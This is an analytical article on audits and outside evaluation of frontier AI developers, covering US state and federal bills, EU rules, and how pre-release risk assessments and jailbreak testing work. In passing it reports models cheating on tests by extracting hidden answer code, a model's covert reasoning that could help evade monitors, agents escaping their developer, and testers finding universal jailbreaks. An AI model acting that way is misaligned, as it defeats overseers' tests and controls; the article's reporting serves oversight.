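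Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objects that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports the same reason. The Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025) lists other provisions that made the bill controversial, including new liability for developers and a requirement that they be able to shut a model down completely. The audit clause was one part of a large bill, so the veto is poor evidence that Newsom objected to audits.

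Newsom then convened a group of experts on frontier models, whose final report in June 2025 recommended third-party assessments. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, at first had no audit requirement, but an Assembly committee proposed one that July. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The delay was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The clause was far milder than the one in SB 1047, but the law Newsom signed less than three months later did not include it.

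New York's audit clause lasted an even shorter time. Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced* (2025) describes an early version of the RAISE Act with yearly independent audits and fines of up to 15% of a developer's computing costs. Eight organisations, including the technology trade groups NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed the bill in a letter to the legislature's leaders, published as R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. They singled out the annual audits, which they said would cause delays that would hurt new companies most. That objection was much weaker for the version the legislature eventually passed, which covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for frontier models.

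That version no longer contained the audits. Accounts differ on when they were removed. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York passed an audit requirement, then dropped it during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. But the amended text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) has no audit clause, and Carnegie Endowment found none in the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. The clause must therefore have been removed before that vote, not during the later negotiations over the governor's signature. The amended bill still required developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them.

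Two other states considered similar clauses. In Michigan, Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, proposed a yearly audit of whether a developer complied with the law and with its own protocol. An earlier, more detailed Illinois bill, HB 3506, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, required a "reputable third-party auditor" to report each year on any failure to follow the protocol and on possible false statements or improper redactions. The developer had to publish the report within 90 days of its completion.

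HB 3506 also required the auditor to list every part of the protocol that was too unclear to judge compliance. This was clever, because a developer's vagueness would have appeared in a public report. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights raises the same problem about SB 315, noting that several developers' frameworks contain statements such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

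### How Illinois passed SB 315

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52-5 in May 2026 and the House 110-0 on May 27. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's annual compliance audit as the most significant difference from the California and New York laws.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Secure AI Project supported the bill. NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told a legislative committee on May 20 that it remained concerned about the audits. According to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, TechNet objected that private firms would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards. NetChoice (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill or, failing that, to strike the subsection on audits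 and keep the rest. By June 2026, then, NetChoice could accept, as second best, a law that required published safety frameworks.

The lawmakers had amended the bill to clarify who could serve as an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, in response to concerns from Secure AI Project, Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. They also moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens couldn't sue under the law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, said colleagues had checked whether anyone could do the audits and found both small specialist firms and large international accounting firms.

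These changes probably made the bill easier to vote for, but they don't explain why audits succeeded in Illinois after failing elsewhere. California's 2025 clause also limited the audit to whether a developer followed its own protocol, and it gave developers more than four years to prepare. The trade groups hadn't softened their opposition either, and several that fought the New York clause also fought the Illinois one.

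By 2026, the law in other states and the position of two leading developers had changed. California and New York already required large companies to write safety frameworks and follow them, so an Illinois audit would check a document the companies already had to produce. SB 1047 would have introduced the duties and the audit at the same time.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315 throughout its passage. OpenAI's chief of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's policy now centred on getting similar laws passed in a series of states. If several states adopt almost the same law, a developer can comply with all of them together, and Congress has a model to copy. Akerman notes that the bill's supporters were open about using it to promote national policy, and that Didech would have preferred federal action. A trade association has a much harder time persuading legislators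 that a requirement is impossible when two of the companies it would bind have asked for it. The clause probably survived mainly because the developers supported it, though one state's vote isn't enough to prove that.

The companies may also have supported the audit because it would require little of them. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, which favours the law, calls the audit relatively modest because it doesn't assess whether the safeguards are good enough. A company that expects to follow its own framework gives up little by letting an auditor confirm that it does, and may avoid a stricter law. The companies' support may still be sincere, but it might not extend to an audit that assesses whether their safeguards are adequate.

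Alarm over escaping AI agents can't have decided the vote, because the companies disclosed those incidents in the summer, after both chambers had acted.

California returned to the subject in September, when Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio reports that one sets standards for independent verification organisations and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise in November on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept embedded evaluators. In a Carnegie survey that spring, roughly three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models.

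### What the developers want

The industry's collective position used to be much more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which leading developers set up, described third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate". Under that approach, an outside assessment complements the developer's own testing, which first examines what a model can do and then whether the safeguards work.

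OpenAI went further in September 2026, when Lehane endorsed the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. OpenAI supported parts of the bill and not necessarily all of it, though some later reports simply describe the company as backing the Act.

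CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that by October 2026 the company's representatives had been showing lawmakers a private draft of a bill it had written. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

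Under the draft, the government could act only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer threatened harm on the scale that California and New York treat as catastrophic. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces the draft to a framework that Anthropic published in June. That framework would cover a developer of very large models only if it earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

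Two details of the draft are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's other positions. The company has endorsed FAS's idea of pooling funding for evaluators, but its draft would let developers pay evaluators themselves, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Anthropic also wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate unless there was a strong federal law, but the October draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. These two positions are consistent only if the draft is strong enough to replace the state laws it would override, and Bullock's comparison gives some reason to doubt that.

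Microsoft has also suggested outside evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast. Three large companies are now open to the idea in some form, so the argument with developers is moving from whether outsiders should check them to how much power those outsiders should have. Federal legislation gives companies another reason to take part, because it could replace a growing number of different state requirements with a single one.

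### The FRONTIER Act and the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft included a form of third-party audit and had several supporters from both parties. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the draft's plan to override state laws on the development of AI models. Some in the industry disliked the audits, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime".

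The sponsors then limited the draft to frontier safety and narrowed the part that overrode state law. King reports that Bullock, who had considered the draft harmful overall, called the new bill by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. Nathan Calvin of Encode described it as meaningfully better than the draft. ARI still objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations and set no end date for its limits on state law.

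By mid-November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). It had gone to two House committees, and Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called for a committee vote. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

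The new Congress will have Democratic majorities and face a Republican president. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Wiener will serve in the House and has a plan for independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them. Outside checks will therefore have experienced supporters and considerable public interest.

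Supporters disagree about who should do the checking. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models. He considers third-party audits insufficient on their own, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X that raises concerns about bottlenecks for new companies. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a testing process led by the government's standards agency, NIST. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. People who hold these views may see private auditors as a weak substitute for a regulator.

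State law will be the other difficulty. Companies value a federal act partly because it would replace state requirements, but many Democrats resisted the June draft for the same reason. A Democratic House could remove that provision and lose some Republican and industry support, or keep it and lose groups like ARI. The bill would also need the signature of President Trump, whose administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. An audit requirement has a better chance in 2027 than before, but the FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass unchanged.

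### Support outside the United States

Nearly 30 countries support a 2026 joint statement calling for independent evaluation of AI, according to a count by Finland's foreign ministry reported by Jefferson Public Radio. As a joint statement, it places no legal duty on developers. It also calls for evaluation rather than audits, so the governments that support it do not necessarily support mandatory audits.

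The signatories might still have some leverage. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that mid-sized countries could combine their economic influence with California's to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the statement's guidelines. Pasi Rajala of the Finnish foreign ministry also saw a key role for California. Working with the state is attractive because most of these countries are too small a market to impose conditions alone.

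European Union law already lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute (2026) supported draft rules that would specify the access this involves, including model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission's powers don't oblige developers to hire an auditor, but the European think tank interface has called for mandatory external assessment. It argues that EU law already requires outside checks on medical devices, machinery and very large online platforms, and asks why general-purpose AI models should be exempt when products such as syringes and boilers aren't.

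O'Shaughnessy doubts that countries can agree on an international framework for evaluating commercial AI systems until the United States has its own. Most of the companies concerned are American, and the records an auditor would need are in the United States.

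## What a pre-deployment risk assessment involves

Whoever checks frontier developers will need to know before a model's release how dangerous it is. At present the developer assesses this, and an outsider either repeats part of the assessment or reads it.

A pre-deployment risk assessment has seven steps: describing how harm could occur, setting a capability threshold, testing the model's abilities, testing its safeguards, estimating the remaining risk, deciding whether to release the model, and getting outside review. For example, a developer about to release a model might worry that it would help criminals with little training break into hospital networks.

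### How harm could come about, and where to draw the line

In threat modelling, the developer lists who might cause harm, what they would have to do and what stops them today. For example, criminals may already be able to buy stolen passwords but not know how to move through a hospital's network unnoticed. If so, the tests should focus on that skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes this approach in biology, suggesting that one of a novice's main obstacles is hands-on laboratory skill. For cyberattacks, it describes three disasters: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the financial system.

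Assessors test only for the dangers they have identified. OpenAI's June 2026 cyber threat model for GPT-5.6 covered attacks by people. The company also tested the model for misbehaviour, but didn't count that as a possible route to a catastrophic cyberattack. In September, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, its threat model for Astra included attacks that the model starts without being asked.

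A developer can ask its staff what they have missed, but people who work on the same product probably share some blind spots. Outside biologists and security researchers have different blind spots, and intelligence agencies know about attacks that companies have never heard of. OpenAI held a two-day workshop on biological threats with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. It also shows selected outsiders scenarios that it considers too dangerous to publish.

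The developer then decides what level of ability would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. It rates a model "Critical" if the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without a human. The developer has to turn descriptions like these into test scores. Suppose the hospital developer works with security experts to build 50 practice break-ins. It might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards if it completes at least 20.

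The number 20 is a judgement, and a developer whose model scored 21 might be tempted to reconsider it. For Astra, OpenAI began retiring two of its three tests for the Critical biology threshold and added three new ones. Astra didn't reach the threshold on any of the four tests in the new set. OpenAI considers the new tests more informative and published the old results one last time, so the change was probably an ordinary improvement. But a company that chooses the tests, the pass mark and the release date can't prove that by itself. An outsider could confirm it if they had received the tests and the pass mark before the results came in.

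### Finding out what the model can do

A model's score depends partly on how hard the testers try. In the hospital example, the model completes 12 of the 50 practice break-ins when the testers use ordinary prompts. They then give it better software tools and two days per task instead of two hours, and switch to a version not trained to refuse. With these changes it completes 26, so the developer has to add safeguards.

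OpenAI treats its own capability results as a lower bound. Its experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser without hints. Astra produced its first working attack after 29 hours, so it would have failed a test with a one-day limit. That attack was on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

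A developer with a launch date has a reason to stop testing once the score looks comfortably low. An outside tester lacks that incentive and can also report how much effort went into the test. But outsiders don't always find more. The security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 tasks involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the previous family, solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, working on different targets, got a more alarming result.

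Refusals can hide a model's knowledge, so OpenAI counts them as correct answers in some biology tests, which gives a cautious upper estimate of that knowledge. Testers learn more from a version with no safeguards. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, that version of GPT-5.6 Sol found a way past some of the screening systems meant to catch dangerous DNA orders, though the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use.

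Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of hacking tasks built from past software flaws, but it may have memorized some of them from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff, and Astra still did much better than Sol.

METR's (2026) estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated cheating. A time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

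METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. Its independent judgement therefore relied partly on the developer's own data. METR disclosed publicly that its measurement had failed, and OpenAI also reported this in the system card.

### Attacking the safeguards

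The hospital model has crossed its threshold, so the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, adds a second model that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous answers, and bans suspicious accounts. The developer then hires people to try to get past these safeguards. A technique that defeats a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on many requests without being redesigned.

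Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks despite the safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private companies also attacked the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI fixed every weakness they found before it launched the model.

Despite those results, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its own testing, often within hours, and they seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. AISI could see the monitoring model's reasoning, the exact wording of the policies and live feedback on what the filters had flagged, none of which a criminal would have. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expects that further testing would find similar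 ones.

AISI had done much the same to the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how well it worked.

Safeguards can still make misuse harder. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers found weaknesses in every system they examined, but that of two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other for some types of request. Since every system tested had weaknesses, the effort required to break one is more informative than a pass or fail. This figure is more convincing from an institute that has broken many developers' safeguards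 than from a developer testing its own product, because readers have more reason to believe the attackers were skilled.

### What 300 failed attacks prove

Suppose the hospital developer's testers make 300 independent attempts to misuse the model, and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be above zero.

If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A success rate above 1% would therefore produce at least one success in more than 95% of such tests, which makes 1% the "95% upper bound". When *p* is small, the chance that every attempt fails is roughly *e*^(−*pn*), which equals 5% when *pn* is about 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

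Now suppose that people make a million attempts to misuse the model after release.

| True success rate | Chance that 300 test attempts all fail | Expected successes in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 10 |

The test gives some protection against the case in the first row and almost none against the others. The developer would need three million attempts without a success to lower the upper bound to one success in a million. If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the bound would have risen to about 1.6%.

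To estimate the remaining risk, the developer has to estimate how much harm successful jailbreaks would cause. Suppose people make a million attempts a year, one successful jailbreak in 100 leads to a real attack, and one attack in 20 seriously disrupts a hospital. If the jailbreak success rate is at its upper bound of 1 in 100, 10,000 jailbreaks lead to 100 attacks and five disrupted hospitals a year. If it is 1 in 100,000, the same assumptions give one disrupted hospital every 200 years. The 300 failed attempts are consistent with both success rates, and the other two fractions are little better than guesses.

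The calculation also wrongly treats the test attempts as a random sample of what real attackers will do. Most people who ask for something forbidden probably give up quickly, which makes them less of a threat than a hired expert, so a 1% bound may be too pessimistic for average users. But serious attackers adjust their next attempt after each refusal, and they share what works. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak online, the success rate for everyone who copies it could go from almost zero to almost 100% in a day.

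The upper bound also holds only if the attempts are independent. If the testers' 300 attempts were 30 variations on each of ten known tricks, the test might be closer to ten trials than to 300, and the upper bound for ten trials is about 26%.

OpenAI's best reply is that it expects serious cyber misuse to take dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needed a separate jailbreak for each one would soon get stuck. With a 1% chance of success at each step, the chance of getting through ten in a row is one in a hundred billion billion. But this argument fails for a universal jailbreak, which works at every step, so OpenAI concentrates its testing on those. For the same reason, AISI's few successes are more informative than a large number of failures by less skilled testers.

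For Astra, OpenAI also reports results by how many attempts the attacker gets, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. This measures resistance to a persistent attacker better than an average success rate does, because an attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The developer knows its customers and traffic, so it can estimate the number of attempts better than an outsider can. An outsider is better placed to question whether the 300 trials were independent. An outsider is also better placed to insist on publishing the whole range, from five hospitals a year to one every 200 years, because the developer might prefer to describe the risk only as "low".

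### Deciding on release

The developer must decide whether that range is acceptable, given that the same model would help hospitals find and repair their own weaknesses. It could release the model to everyone, restrict the riskiest abilities to vetted customers, improve the safeguards and test again, or not release the model. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group receives an internal report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and the public gets a summary.

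The reasoning behind a decision can go out of date quickly. OpenAI justified broad access to GPT-5.6's hacking skills partly by saying that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks on well-protected targets. About ten weeks later it released Astra, which it rated Critical because Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and limited the most sensitive abilities to vetted users.

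Testing can't determine how many disrupted hospitals are tolerable, and the hospitals and their patients bear the risk. An outsider can't determine this either, but can record what evidence the decision-makers had before the launch and whether it supported their decision. Without that record, the company could later present a better justification than the one it used.

### What outside assessors are for

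The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors.

One task in a risk assessment is to confirm the developer's findings. Assessors rerun the developer's tests, judge whether those tests measure the right thing, or follow the argument from the evidence to the conclusion. Each method misses something. Rerun tests can give different results because model outputs are partly random, and reviewing a test's design won't reveal mistakes in running it. An assessor who only reads the argument learns how the safeguards should work but may not learn how they perform in practice.

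Outsiders can also use their own methods to test whether the developer's conclusion holds, as AISI did with its jailbreaks. The Forum calls this robustness. The third use it lists, supplementation, means lending the developer experts or extra staff for its tests. That may greatly improve the assessment, but it isn't a check on the developer. A system card that thanks outside experts should make clear which of these things they did.

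The Forum largely lets developers decide when assessors come in and how deeply they look. It even allows a company's own staff to do some of the open-ended testing, provided they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work. This might be a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it does little to reassure a reader who doubts the company.

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report is a good example of confirmation. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to still rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether, with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months.

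METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious weaknesses in this survey. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. The survey opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to help rule a danger level in or out. Five people at first gave less reassuring answers, and Anthropic followed up with them to clarify what they meant.

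Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR (2026) pointed out that one participant had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. The error was small, but finding it required the survey materials, which METR had as an outside reviewer and readers of the public report did not.

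METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it. It relied instead on its own tests, and on the fact that the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. A reviewer working before release would not have had that evidence from public use, and METR wrote that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information.

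### How much time and access outsiders get

METR spent just over seven weeks on that review, from March 6 to April 27. It saw Anthropic's internal review of the report, the survey questions and some results from monitoring for faster AI research. For an earlier review, METR (2026) had received the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the later review but didn't, and it removed nothing from it.

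Testers who work to a launch date get much less time. According to NPR, SecureBio agreed on five business days with Astra but received four, so it reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

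AISI ran short of time on Astra too. It found that the model had become much better at reasoning without writing its reasoning down. Astra could solve maths problems this way that would take a person about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve only those that would take a person under 4 minutes. This ability could help a model evade monitoring, but AISI couldn't complete the tests in which Astra acts as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra would get past a monitor.

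Outside evaluators have had better access to models than time to test them. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, its unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI could still have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

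The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may have the best access of any evaluator. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers frequently gave it versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST describes voluntary product improvements as one purpose of this work, but its announcement doesn't include any results or specific fixes.

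### The rules on assessment before release

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept rushed terms because the companies have all the bargaining power. He said the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. No law did so in autumn 2026, when NPR reported this, and EU law only recommends outside evaluation.

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses a systemic risk. The EU's AI Act uses that term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. Signing the Code is voluntary and gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

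Under the Code, a developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

The first exception spares developers from repeating the full assessment for a minor update, but the developer itself makes the initial comparison between the two models. The second could apply quite often. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, so a developer that gives two weeks' notice may search in good faith and find none available.

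In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, but it hasn't become law. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced model unless they take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. Developers could still release a model that did badly in the tests, but they would no longer decide how long testers get with it, or whether they get access at all.

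An executive order President Trump issued in June called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer that gave the full 30 days, or about 21 working days, would meet the AEF-1 minimum.

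The framework may be less voluntary than it sounds. OpenAI showed the government GPT-5.6 before launch. At the government's request, it first released the model only to a small group of partners whose names the government knew. Lawfare also reports that the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, and calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework.

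A government that can delay a launch has bargaining power that private evaluators lack. But if it doesn't publish its tests or its reasoning, developers can't know in advance what standard to meet, and the public can't tell whether a delay was for safety reasons.

### Models already at work inside the company

All these rules treat release as the start of the danger. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it, and want audits to cover internal use. Months before the public hears of a new model, a company's staff may give it access to valuable code, large amounts of computing power and the training of its successors.

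Anthropic's February risk report may not have covered the strongest model its staff were using when it was published. METR notes that the part of the report it reviewed makes claims only about Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The forum commenter joanv, quoting a later system card, noticed that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, went into internal use on February 24 after an alignment review. The commenter recalled that Anthropic published the risk report on the same day. If that date is right, the report's reassuring conclusion about automated research didn't apply to the early version of Mythos Preview.

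Anthropic later issued a separate risk report on Mythos Preview and promised to show some outside reviewers the redacted passages and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. Its August report again covered a more capable model kept for internal use. The commentator Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report described the situation as of July 15, and that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review but hadn't.

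OpenAI treated the internal launch of Astra somewhat like a public one. Staff couldn't use the model widely as a coding agent until it had passed an alignment evaluation and completed a period of restricted use. OpenAI encrypted the model's saved versions, monitored all its tool use, and paused any work that didn't meet the new rules. These precautions, adopted after the Hugging Face break-in, are serious, but OpenAI itself designed the evaluation and decided whether Astra had passed.

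To check such a decision, an outsider would have to examine the model when the company is most secretive about it. The model may still be in training, so the tested version might be obsolete by the time the outsider finishes. Every week of waiting also delays the company's research, which hurts the company much more than delaying one product by a week. California and New York leave this check to the developer.

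METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a period of time instead of a single model. It assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16, and how likely they were to start operating without the company's permission. All four companies took part voluntarily. METR says that none of them redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

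A review like this doesn't depend on a launch date, and it covers models that the company may never sell. But it happens after the fact, so it can't stop staff from starting to use a dangerous model. Preventing that would require a check before the first wide internal use, by someone who knows the company's systems well enough to finish in days. An embedded evaluator might be able to do this, but a team that arrives with each new model probably couldn't.

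## Three questions an auditor can be asked to answer

An auditor can be asked whether a frontier developer follows its own safety framework, whether its controls work, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that a filter will screen every request for help with hacking. The developer keeps that promise if staff switch the filter on in every product, but the filter may still miss a third of the harmful requests. Even a filter that misses one in a hundred may leave too much risk if the model could shut down a power grid.

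Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit of compliance. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises, has outsiders check whether controls work. Under the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, licensed bodies would judge whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level.

### What Illinois auditors will check

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the audit for large frontier developers. It uses California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists four Senate amendments on May 21 and none in the House, so the text the Senate passed that day should be the one the governor signed.

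A large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Most of the rest of the Act takes effect a year earlier, but the duty to publish and follow a framework starts on the same day as the audit duty. An auditor starting that day would have no past compliance with the Illinois framework duty to examine, although the company might already have spent two years under California's. The Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

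The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with technical experts in frontier model safety. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that the pool of candidates will be small at first, because traditional auditors may lack safety expertise and safety researchers may lack audit experience. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result of the audit.

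The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever it publishes under the Act. It can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict notes and copies. The Illinois clause mentions only materials. The matching clause in the FRONTIER Act adds records, personnel and systems, so an Illinois auditor would have a weaker legal claim to interview an engineer or run a test.

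The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also list the auditor's methods, the kinds of information reviewed, and the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

The auditor must also assess the company's "internal controls" in detail, which comes closer to testing whether controls work. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define that term. The Act's only example is how the company appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible for implementation, which suggests that lawmakers had management in mind more than filters and monitoring software. An auditor could test a filter under this heading, but could probably meet the requirement by reviewing only how management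 is organised.

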